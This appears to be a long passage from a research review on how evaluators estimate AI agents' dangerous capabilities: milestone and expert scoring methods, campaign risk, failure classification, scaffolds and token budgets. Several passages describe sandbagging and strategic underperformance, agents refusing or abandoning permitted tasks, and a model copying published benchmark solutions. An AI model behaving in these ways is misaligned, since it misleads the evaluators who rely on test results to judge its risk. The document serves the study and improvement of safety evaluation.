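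The team graded the complete runs in two ways. The strict grading counted a run as a success only if the agent had submitted the correct answer to every milestone in the prescribed order. The true success rate under this grading fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. The second grading required only a correct final answer. The true rate then fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimate was too low on all seven.

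| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Runs that passed every milestone in order | Runs with the right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle trail | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% |
| Quantities of a refrigerant | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% |
| Sales figures in a file | 77% (84%) | 73% | 95% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% |
| Modifying a script twice | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |

Chance could explain two of the seven misses, which were smaller than two percentage points, because 100 runs measure the true rate only to within several points. Chance can't explain the larger gaps. On the puzzle trail, the agents got the final answer twice as often as estimated from the milestones.

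Agents sometimes reach the right answer by routes that the milestones do not cover. They can do the steps in another order, skip one, or guess an intermediate result. In one task, the agent sometimes worked in marathons per hour when the evaluators had expected kilometres per hour. An agent can also do a step correctly but never submit it. The true success rate is the chance of finishing by the prescribed route plus the chance of finishing by any other route, and the product of the milestone rates estimates only the first of these. An upper limit on that product is therefore not an upper limit on the true success rate.

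How much this matters depends on the task. Another of Phuong's tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, has three milestones that seem to allow only one order: download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. The faults in a large program can be fixed in many orders, so any prescribed sequence will leave out most of the ways to succeed. Obtaining money or computing power on the open internet seems much more like fixing the program than setting up the wallet. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to grow with the complexity of the task, but their ten tasks were short and most had success rates above 20%, so the experiment shows the direction of the error but not its size for a long and dangerous task.

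The script task was the only one where the method failed even under the strict grading, and it failed for a different reason. Only seven of the 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. The team started every attempt at the second milestone from one of those seven solutions. When the team started from a solution written by a person instead, the estimate rose by a factor of about 40, from 0.1% to 4.3%, which was above the true rate of 1%.

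### Scoring an expert's help

When an agent could not pass the milestones, Phuong and colleagues had a further method, *expert best-of-N*. At every step, the model writes *N* possible next actions. The evaluator sorts them from the most to the least probable according to the model, and an expert selects the first one that would make progress. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. If the expert selects option number *i*, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by

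1 / (*i* × (*i* + 1))

The factor is 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These fractions add up to one over an endless list, so they can serve as probabilities, which lets the method express the expert's help in bits of information.

The method underestimates success on easy steps because the factor can never exceed one half. Suppose a task has ten steps, all so easy that the model's first suggestion is always good. The expert takes the first option ten times, and the method estimates a (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024, chance of success. An agent that gets each of those steps right 99% of the time would finish the task in about 90% of runs.

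In practice, the expert method also gave estimates that were far too low. In the repeated doubling task, the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on through eight milestones. The agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the expert method estimated 0.4%, which is what eight halvings produce. On the refrigerant task, the method estimated 0.2%, but agents reached the right answer 91% of the time. Across the ten tasks, Højmark and colleagues found little correlation between the expert estimates and the true rates.

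A correct factor would compare the chance that the agent takes a good action by itself with the chance that it does so under the expert's guidance. It would be close to one at a step where nearly every option works. Højmark and colleagues also argue that no conversion table could correct the scores. If trivial steps, such as printing a greeting, are repeatedly added to the end of an easy task, each one adds at least another bit of supposed help but hardly changes the true success rate, so the easy task eventually has the same score as a hard one. The team tried an alternative in which the expert counts the options that would make progress and uses their share of all the options as the step's success rate. This gave 98% on the doubling task but only 24% on the refrigerant task, so this estimate can also be far too low.

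Both of Phuong's methods err toward making a capable agent look safe. Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing techniques from physics and engineering, where researchers have long had to estimate rare events. One such technique, multilevel splitting, keeps the simulated runs that come closest to the event, continues from copies of them, and repeats this until some reach it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts the technique to rare behaviours of language models, using their internal activations. The adapted version produced fewer estimates of exactly zero than the methods it was compared with, and its estimates were often more accurate.

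### From one run to a campaign

A bound such as one in 2,700 applies to a single run, but someone with access to an agent could run it thousands of times. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* what a record of failures shows about a *campaign* of many attempts. They use "attempt" to mean one try at one milestone, not a run of the whole task, and they call a record with no successes a clean sheet.

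The answer depends on what a failure costs the agent. Imagine an agent that has opened an account, rented a server and installed its software, and then fails to keep the server running. If the provider reacts by closing the account, the agent has to start again from the beginning. If the account and server remain, it can try the last step again. With *k* milestones, a success rate of *p* at each and *B* attempts in total, the chance of completing the task is approximately

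- *Bp*^*k* if every failure erases all progress
- (*Bp*)^*k* / *k*! if the agent keeps all progress

If failures erase progress, the agent needs *k* successes in a row. A given run of *k* attempts has probability *p*^*k* of succeeding throughout, and a run can start at roughly *B* different points, so the risk grows in proportion to the number of attempts, *B*. If failures don't erase progress, the *k* successes can be anywhere among the *B* attempts. There are about *B*^*k*/*k*! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so the risk grows with the *k*th power of *B*. (*k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*.) For a task with four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk if failures erase progress and multiplies it by 16 if they don't. Both estimates hold only while completion is unlikely, and the second also needs *Bp* to be small.

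Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to the Gemini record of ten failures at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts the agent could have while the evaluator can still say, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. At that confidence level, ten failures at one milestone are consistent with a success rate of up to 31%. But the four rates cannot all be that high, because the chance of forty failures would be about one in 2.6 million. If the four rates are equal, they can be at most 8.8%, a rate at which all forty attempts would fail 2.5% of the time.

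An agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time passes four in a row about once in 16,600 tries. If every failure erases its progress, it can have 166 chances to start such a run before the total risk reaches 1%. A run takes four attempts, so the last one must start three attempts before the end, which makes the limit 169 attempts. This count slightly overstates the risk, because a successful run can start only when the agent is at the beginning of the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raised the limit to 185 with a computer search through every combination of rates consistent with the record.

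If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts. At a rate of 8.8%, an agent gets four successes about 0.8% of the time in ten attempts and about 1.2% of the time in eleven. The short formula would give 2.5% for ten attempts, which is too high because *Bp* is close to one here. So the same forty failures support 169 attempts or 10, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress, which none of the forty runs measured.

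More testing widens the gap, as the calculations for other numbers of failures show:

| Failures at each of four milestones | Attempts allowed if failures erase progress | Attempts allowed if the agent keeps progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of failures roughly halves the highest success rate consistent with the record. If progress is lost, the risk depends on the fourth power of that rate, so the agent can make about 15 times as many attempts at the same risk. If progress is kept, the agent can make only about twice as many, and covering a long campaign takes an impractical number of tests. Showing that the risk over a million attempts is at most one in 10,000 would take about 1,200 failures if progress is lost and 16 million if it is kept.

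Many real tasks are in between, with some points at which the agent's progress is safe. The longest stretch without such a point matters most, because the agent needs an unbroken run of successes to cross it, whereas it will almost certainly get through the shorter stretches over a long campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that the most efficient test plan divides nearly all its attempts equally among the milestones of the long stretches and makes almost none on the rest. An evaluator who spreads the same number of tests evenly over the whole task wastes many of them.

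For digital tasks, the assumption that a failure erases all earlier progress is often too optimistic. The AI Village agents' website stayed online during the 26 days they looked for a venue. Developers also preserve progress on purpose. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes how training examples are generated for NorthCUA, an agent that operates ordinary computer programs. Its developers save the state of the software and the agent's history whenever it passes a milestone, so that a late failure doesn't force the agent to repeat completed work. They can keep several successful states and try different continuations from each. A user who can save a machine's state can do the same, at least for the parts of a task that don't depend on an outside party who might react. Unless an evaluator has a specific reason to think that a failure would set the agent back, such as evidence that a provider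 closes accounts after one suspicious action, 10 is a more prudent reading of the Gemini record than 169.

### Conditions that the failures do not test

Even the limit of 10 attempts holds only under several conditions, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state next to their results. They present the Gemini calculation as an illustration of what would follow, not as a finding about those models.

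One condition is that the agent cannot complete the task without reaching the milestones. The experiment with final answers shows how easily this condition can fail, even on tasks that people chose because they seemed to have only one route. A mathematical limit on the agent's success by the prescribed route does not apply to routes that nobody listed.

The calculation also assumes that no hidden cause links the attempts. Suppose one provider in twenty has weak security checks, and an agent passes all four milestones at such a provider and none anywhere else. Tests at randomly chosen providers would find a success rate of 5% at each milestone. Multiplying these rates gives about a one in 160,000 chance of completing the task, but the true chance is one in twenty. Multiplying is valid only if success at one milestone does not make success at the next more likely than the tests suggest. Otherwise,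 the evaluator can rely only on the fact that an agent cannot complete the whole task more often than it completes any one milestone. The forty Gemini failures would then limit the chance of success in one run to about 8.8%, instead of one in 16,600.

Engineers have met the same problem when testing the parts of a safety system separately. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Bishop and Povyakalo on systems that fail only if every part fails. If the failures may depend on one another in any way, testing the parts is no better than testing the complete system the same number of times. METR's repeated runs tend to pass together or fail together, which suggests that features of the particular task decide many outcomes and gives evaluators some reason to worry about this dependence in AI agents. Evaluators can reduce the problem by varying the websites, accounts and machines between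 attempts, although ten attempts at each milestone allow little variety.

A third condition is that the agent's success rate from a prepared state must be at least as high as its rate from any state it reaches by itself. The argument fails if a prepared state is too hard, but it still holds if the state is too easy, because that only makes the agent look more dangerous than it is.

There is evidence that prepared states are often easier than real ones. Agents that work through a task by themselves accumulate mistakes, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their own earlier errors are still in view. Showing the model only its most recent turns improved performance. A clean prepared state similarly removes the old errors. For this reason, *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) separately reports how often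 a model chooses the right action from correct intermediate states and how often it completes the task when its own actions determine what comes next. If all prepared states were easier than real ones, failure at every milestone would be stronger evidence that the agent can't complete the task than it appears to be.

But a prepared state is also someone else's work, and agents can be bad at continuing it. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents two versions of each task, one starting from scratch and the other from the files of an earlier agent that had declared the task finished although hidden tests still failed. The request and the hidden tests were the same. On one set of tasks, success was 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when agents started from the inherited files, depending on the agent, even though the median set of files already passed 98.4%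 of the tests. The agents tended to accept the work they inherited. One looked over the changes, ran the program's own tests and submitted the work without altering a file, although it could pass all 11 failing tests when it started from scratch.

Those files contained hidden faults, whereas evaluators try to make their prepared states correct, so the size of the drop does not carry over to prepared states. Still, the experiment shows that an agent may fail from a state another author left behind and succeed from one it built itself. In Højmark and colleagues' script task, however, the agent did worse from its own poor solutions to the first milestone than from one a person had written. An evaluator can check how much the choice of state matters by preparing several for each milestone, including some from the agent's own successful runs if there are any.

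Finally, the agent must not improve from one attempt to the next. Milestone tests usually start every attempt from the same saved state, with no memory of earlier attempts. In real use, an agent may keep notes, read the error message from its last failure and try something else. The limit on its success rate must therefore hold after every possible history of earlier attempts. Ten failures from a fresh start provide no evidence about an eleventh attempt that begins with a record of the first ten.

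## Experiments that improve the scaffold or the training

A statistical limit on an agent's success rate is calculated as if every failed run were evidence about the agent, but some runs fail because of the setup. If a bug cuts off the end of the instructions in five of ten failed runs, only the other five are evidence about the agent, and the limit rises from 26% to 45%. To find out how often the setup causes failures, evaluators read failed runs and sort them by cause, or improve the scaffold or the training and rerun the test.

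### Sorting failures by cause

METR has written guidelines for this sorting. It wants a test score to reflect what a moderate amount of further work could get out of a model, without making the evaluator do all of that work. The evaluator first makes sure that the model has had basic training in following instructions and using tools, gives it the best scaffold available, and then assigns each remaining failure to one of three classes. A new employee in an accounts office could provide an example of each:

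- He fills in half of a form because he assumes that a colleague does the rest. One sentence from his manager fixes this on every later form. METR calls a failure *spurious* if it has nothing to do with underlying ability and a small fix removes it on almost any task.
- He misunderstands a difficult tax rule, and his manager cannot tell whether an explanation would be enough. METR calls a failure *real* if it has no obvious fix.
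- He checks every figure three times and misses the deadline. Telling him to check less would save this report but might spoil the next one, where accuracy matters more. METR calls this a *tradeoff*, because the easy correction for one kind of task may cause trouble on another.

METR asks evaluators to correct every spurious failure, including those that first appear in the final test. They can fix the fault and repeat the run, get the agent past the obstacle and let it continue, or count the run as a success. They should try to fix real failures using a separate set of practice tasks, but any that remain in the final test count as failures. Evaluators can correct tradeoffs as if they were spurious failures, or work on them using the practice tasks and then accept the ones that remain.

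METR based the classes on its experience of which failures were easy to fix. When it published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way and had not experimentally confirmed that the classes are natural groups or behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

METR's lists of examples cover many of the practical steps at which agents stall.

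| What stops the agent | METR's class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The browsing tool does not show part of a page | Tradeoff | A patch for one website may not help on others |
| A service detects automated visitors and blocks them | Spurious | The obstacle did not affect the people who tried the task |
| The agent submits unchecked work with most of its token budget left | Spurious | A reminder of the remaining budget can fix this on any task |
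| The agent forgets the goal of a long task | Real | Nobody knows an easy fix |
| The agent's notes to itself leave out something it needs later | Tradeoff | Longer notes fill up the model's limited memory |

An evaluator who sees only that an agent lost track of a long task cannot tell whether the failure came from the model or from the way the scaffold shortens the record of earlier steps.

An agent blocked by a website is a harder case. METR treats the block as a bug in the task, which makes sense if the task only happens to use that website. But if causing the harm requires an account with a company, the agent would also face the company's checks in a real attempt, and the safety argument relies partly on them. Letting the agent past the checks usefully measures what it could do with an account, but only testing whether it can get one provides evidence about the bottleneck step.

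In 2024, METR applied the classes to 152 failed runs by agents built on GPT-4o. It judged 68 failures to be real, 78 spurious and 6 tradeoffs. Just over half therefore seemed easy to fix without adapting the agent to a particular task. Bad reasoning was the most common cause, at about 28%. These figures depend on people's judgement of what would be easy to fix, and a fix that looks easy may not work.

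### Faults in the tasks

Sometimes an agent does the task correctly but the test marks it as a failure. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks in a widely used test of coding agents and repaired or removed 480. One task was to give the names of installed applications. Agents that followed the instructions answered "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". No agent had solved this task before the repair, and all five systems in the comparison solved it afterwards. Among 27 tasks with repaired instructions, there were 18 that no earlier agent had solved, and all the most advanced systems now solve 15.

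Faults can also make agents look more capable than they are. One model had copied published solutions from a website on 351 of the tasks it solved. After Dan and colleagues blocked the website, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

Something similar happened with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of research papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, posted in December 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% under the original grading. The benchmark's maintainers then accepted eight correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected and removed one impossible task, which raised the score to 95%. They had not noticed these errors when they built the test, because the best agents then scored only about 20%. The errors appeared when stronger agents solved tasks in ways they had not foreseen.

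A task that no agent completes may be too hard or may be broken, and the record of failures looks the same in both cases, so evaluators of dangerous capabilities should worry about broken tasks. To guard against them, Dan and colleagues had an engineer solve the task from the repaired instructions alone, without having seen the original task or its solution. An evaluator who relies on a failed step as evidence of safety can run a similar check by asking a person to do that step with the agent's tools and instructions.

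### What extra work added in 2024 and 2025

In another 2024 study, METR measured how much the developer's post-training improved an agent and how much an outside team could add. Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. METR ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server or building a small web service. In a simple scaffold, GPT-4 solved 5% of them before post-training, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points (the two scores are rounded), about as much as its best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

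METR then tried to improve the agent itself. It rewrote the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose by another 8 points, to 38%. This increase was not statistically significant, but the changes may still have helped. Each score had a margin of error of six points, so the true gain could have been anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points.

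The study's figures could be too high or too low. METR included some groups of tasks only after an earlier agent had succeeded at a few of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents, and it spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. But the tasks were not dangerous, and OpenAI may have trained its models less for dangerous tasks, which would leave others more room to improve them. METR could also train the models only through OpenAI's restricted service. METR also found that two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its simplest one with the same model, a side result that has held up well since. A poor scaffold can therefore easily lower a score.

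AISI found larger gains from scaffolds in the same period. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agent built by outside developers on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix reported faults in real software. The outside scaffolds helped most in late 2024, when they increased the average success rate by almost 40%. Even the newest model in a minimal scaffold did not catch up with the best agent of the previous generation.

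By late 2025 the two trends showed signs of converging, and AISI says it is difficult to determine why. Scaffolds may matter less for newer models, developers may not yet have built good scaffolds for them, or the test may have become too easy. An easy test would make the trends converge even if scaffolds still mattered, because no scaffold can add more than ten points to a score of 90%. The scores collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) are ambiguous in the same way. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. One scaffold near the top of the Claude range has about a hundred lines of code.

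### What scaffolds add in 2026

The CORE-Bench maintainers also found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. It scored 78% in Claude Code, the scaffold Anthropic sells for programming, before they corrected any grading errors. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a corrected version with 39 tasks. In the table, "developer's scaffold" means OpenAI's Codex CLI for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the two Claude models. The models' reasoning settings differ between some runs.

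| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

The scaffold that nearly halved GPT-5.4's score gave Opus 4.6 a perfect score, so an evaluator cannot approve a scaffold once and use it for every model. For Opus 4.5, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code shrank from 36 points to less than eight on the corrected tasks. Faults in the original test may therefore have caused part of the apparent scaffold effect.

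For example, in one task the links to the research data pointed to a folder that did not exist. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6, in the same scaffold, repaired the links and found the right answer. This case does not fit neatly into METR's classes, because the broken links were a fault in the setup but another model could repair them.

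Scaffolds made less difference in the coding test by Dan and colleagues, who ran three models with public weights in three scaffolds each. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could add little for those two models.

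Tests with more room for improvement give larger gaps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect. An evaluator who overlooked the defect and counted those runs as failures would have found a gap of 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool, which could explain part of the difference.

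Small tests can exaggerate such gaps. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average score on customer-service tasks by 0.267 on a 0-to-1 scale. That amounts to four of 15 tasks, and the agent tried each task only once.

Tests on websites are the most relevant to the practical steps that stop agents. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 22 tests and estimated, for nine of them, how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on real websites. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58, because the data covered only two scaffolds. If it is roughly right, changing the scaffold can reorder the models almost completely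 on tasks where agents have to sign up for services or make bookings. Adding more tasks of the same kind would hardly help, so Hardy and colleagues recommend testing the same models in several scaffolds.

Agreement on rankings would not be enough for a safety argument, because an inability argument depends on how often an agent succeeds. A better scaffold could lift every model above the threshold without changing their order.

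### Missed gains, or gains already captured

This evidence could mean that evaluators regularly miss large gains that other people will find. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. It lists cases in which only the scaffold changed. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% on the original SWE-Bench Pro, and GPT-5.4 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% on a test of command-line work after an automated search for a better scaffold. Some of the paper's other figures come from companies reporting on their own products. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as training them with five to twenty times the computing power would have.

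Zhang and colleagues also say that an experiment would refute their claim if it varied both the model and the scaffold and found that the model mattered more. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes such an experiment on 107 medical tasks with five models. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in results, the scaffold for 12%, particular combinations of the two for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the rest. The figures from Dan and colleagues also suggest that the model matters more. However, Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength, and the model's share is larger when an experiment includes a wide range of models.

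The other reading is that competent post-training now captures most of the gains. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises METR for using its own scaffolds when much of the recent progress had come from products such as Claude Code and Codex. METR's side pointed out in a reply under the essay that it had tested both. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports the most recent comparison, based on time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

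METR compared Claude Code with METR's own simple scaffold on Opus 4.5, and Codex with METR's more elaborate scaffold on GPT-5. When METR repeatedly resampled its data at random, Claude Code beat the simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, no better than chance, and Codex beat the more elaborate one in 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget barely changed the result for Claude Code.

METR was not surprised, because companies build these products for programmers who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who was not there. METR did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained specifically for Codex. It thought this version might do much better in Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

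The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Many of the largest gaps appear when a scaffold is a poor fit for the model. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 51% on the corrected CORE-Bench in one scaffold and 85% or more in the other two. Once a model has a suitable scaffold, further work on coding tasks has usually raised scores by less than 10 percentage points. The reassuring reading is therefore best supported for coding, where developers have put the most effort into training and the simplest scaffolds already do well. It has much less support for tasks on websites, and the experiments described here did not include dangerous tasks.

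A small average gain can include a large gain at a single step. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on the corrected CORE-Bench in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of three scaffolds, and so did GPT-5.4. Luck explains part of this, since a model would also solve more tasks with several tries in one scaffold than with one try. But someone who needs an agent to get past a particular step can choose whichever scaffold handles it, regardless of its average score.

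Under METR's guidelines, evaluators only have to declare that they know of no easy way to make the model dramatically better. They do not have to rule out every possible improvement. Ideally, another team then tries to prove that declaration wrong.

### Gains from people and gains from new inputs

How hard evaluators should try to elicit a capability depends on what they want to rule out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most a person could get out of a model by prompting it, building a scaffold or training it further. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates the most the model might do on new inputs during use, even if nobody is trying to improve it.

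For the first purpose, the result holds if the red team is at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might use the model. If such a team cannot get an agent past a bottleneck step, a lone attacker probably cannot either. AISI likewise adjusts its elicitation to the skills, knowledge and computing power of different kinds of attacker.

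No red team can try everything that people will try with a model over the following years. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve, and restrict access if the results become worrying.

A skilled red team does not settle the second question, because the model itself may have performed below its ability in the test. Redwood Research lists three possible reasons. The model may be sandbagging, it may have an aversion to harmful tasks that survived its training, or it may imitate what a person would do when a less human approach would work better. In each case, a different input in real use might bring out an ability that the test missed.

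Evaluators can respond by testing a version of the model that the developer has trained to help with any request, or by training the model on the dangerous task. Both methods work only if the model also underperforms during that training, so that the training can correct it. An aversion to harm will probably appear if the training includes some harmful tasks, but highly selective sandbagging might not. Suppose a developer trains the model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model holds back on only one of the test tasks, the training gives no opportunity to correct that behaviour, and the low score on that task does not show that the model is unable to do it.

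AISI tested models released up to October 2025 and found that they could sometimes underperform strategically when evaluators told them to. It had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

### Tasks that agents avoid

Agents also avoid or abandon tasks without any sign that they are doing so strategically, as some models did in RepliBench. METR's guidelines count several forms of this behaviour as spurious failures. An agent may refuse on ethical grounds, wrongly state that it cannot use the internet, wait for an approval that will never come, attempt only an easier version of the task, or stop with most of its token budget unused.

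On harmless tasks, giving up seems to be a minor cause of failure. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to sort 56 failed runs on the corrected CORE-Bench and found seven where the agent gave up without an answer. In 14, the agent kept trying unsuccessful repairs until time ran out. In the coding test by Dan and colleagues, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the typical successful one, so most of the agents that failed had not stopped early.

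All seven cases of giving up occurred in OpenCode or CORE-Agent. The developers' own scaffolds had none, but they had only ten failures in total. So an agent's persistence may depend partly on its scaffold. The share of failures due to giving up could be higher in tests of dangerous capabilities, because reproducing a research paper gives a model no ethical reason to hold back.

Evaluators should leave out runs in which the agent never tried the step, just as they leave out runs spoiled by a bug. They can check whether the agent tried by reading the transcripts, but a half-hearted attempt is harder to recognise than a refusal.

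METR suggests a way to check whether an evaluation would overcome this kind of underperformance. Evaluators train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret password, then run their full evaluation on it, including elicitation, without the password. Ideally, the final score matches the model's score with the password. If it stays low, the procedure could also miss abilities that another model has but does not use.

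## Experiments that give the agent more computing budget

An evaluator who has found a good scaffold still has to decide when to stop a run. Most set a *token budget*, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model may read and write in one attempt. The model uses up the budget faster as a run goes on, because it rereads a growing record of its earlier actions each time it chooses the next one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro use about 473,000 tokens, while 250 turns use about 16 million, or about 34 times as many.

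A score doesn't show whether an agent failed because it ran out of tokens or because it didn't know how to continue, so an evaluator has to record why each run ended. McFadyen and colleagues did this in tests where agents learned whether each answer was right. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 39% of the unsolved runs had exhausted the budget. On SWE-Bench Pro only 1% had, and the other unsolved runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer. Models also differ in how often they reach a limit. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a test of software security, models with public weights reached the 90-minute limit on 4.6% of tasks and closed models on 23.3%, so a longer limit could help the closed models more often.

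Readers of published results can rarely make this check. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report scores on the tests they used, and 42 gave no token limit.

### One long attempt or many short ones

With a larger token budget, an evaluator can give the agent one longer attempt or several separate ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, explains that a long attempt gives the agent room to explore and fix its mistakes, while separate attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Long attempts usually need *compaction*, where the scaffold replaces older parts of the record with a summary so the agent can continue past the model's memory limit.

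McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that split the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any short attempt succeeded. Splitting raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, the short attempts did better only when the total budget was above 23 million tokens, presumably because each attempt needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short attempts than with one long one.

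*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that coding agents on long optimisation problems stop learning from their own work after the scaffold has compacted the record a few times. From then on, they improve no faster than they would by starting afresh. On a packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, splitting the budget across three sessions gave better results than using one long session or ten short ones. An evaluator who tries only one way of dividing the budget may therefore miss the best result.

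Separate attempts are not always possible, since a provider may block an agent after one failed sign-up.

### The cyber tasks of March 2026

Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because models lost track of their progress or could not recover from errors. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released in November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a selection of its private tasks, and the security firm Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Success rates kept rising as budgets grew, and they rose more for the newer models. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as tasks the agents could not do.

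AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, it suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At the same pace, the next 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. So success on hard tasks keeps rising with a larger budget, but equal gains require exponentially more tokens.

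The same illustration shows why one long attempt can be worth the tokens it uses. Twenty-five attempts at 2 million tokens use as many tokens as one at 50 million. If the agent had a 5% chance on every task, the 25 short attempts would succeed at least once 72% of the time, far more often than the long attempt's 30%. But an agent that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest also averages 5%, and repeating its short attempts would add nothing. METR's repeated runs of the same task mostly all passed or all failed, which suggests that agents are often closer to the second pattern.

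AISI warned that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, that it could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, and that the results might not carry over to other kinds of tasks.

### Seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, then tested other kinds of task. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also included AISI's existing data from two cyber benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven. On the five new benchmarks, every model used the same scaffold and made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. Agents could keep revising and resubmitting their answers.

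Each attempt could run up to a high cap, and the team recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first gave a correct answer. A single long run therefore shows whether the agent would have succeeded at any smaller budget. AISI calls the plot of these results over all the tasks a *capability curve*, which gives the score at every budget up to the cap. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) points out that long runs may misrepresent performance at small budgets, because an agent that knows it has little time may work differently, just as a person plans a day's work differently from a week's. METR does not know how large this effect is.

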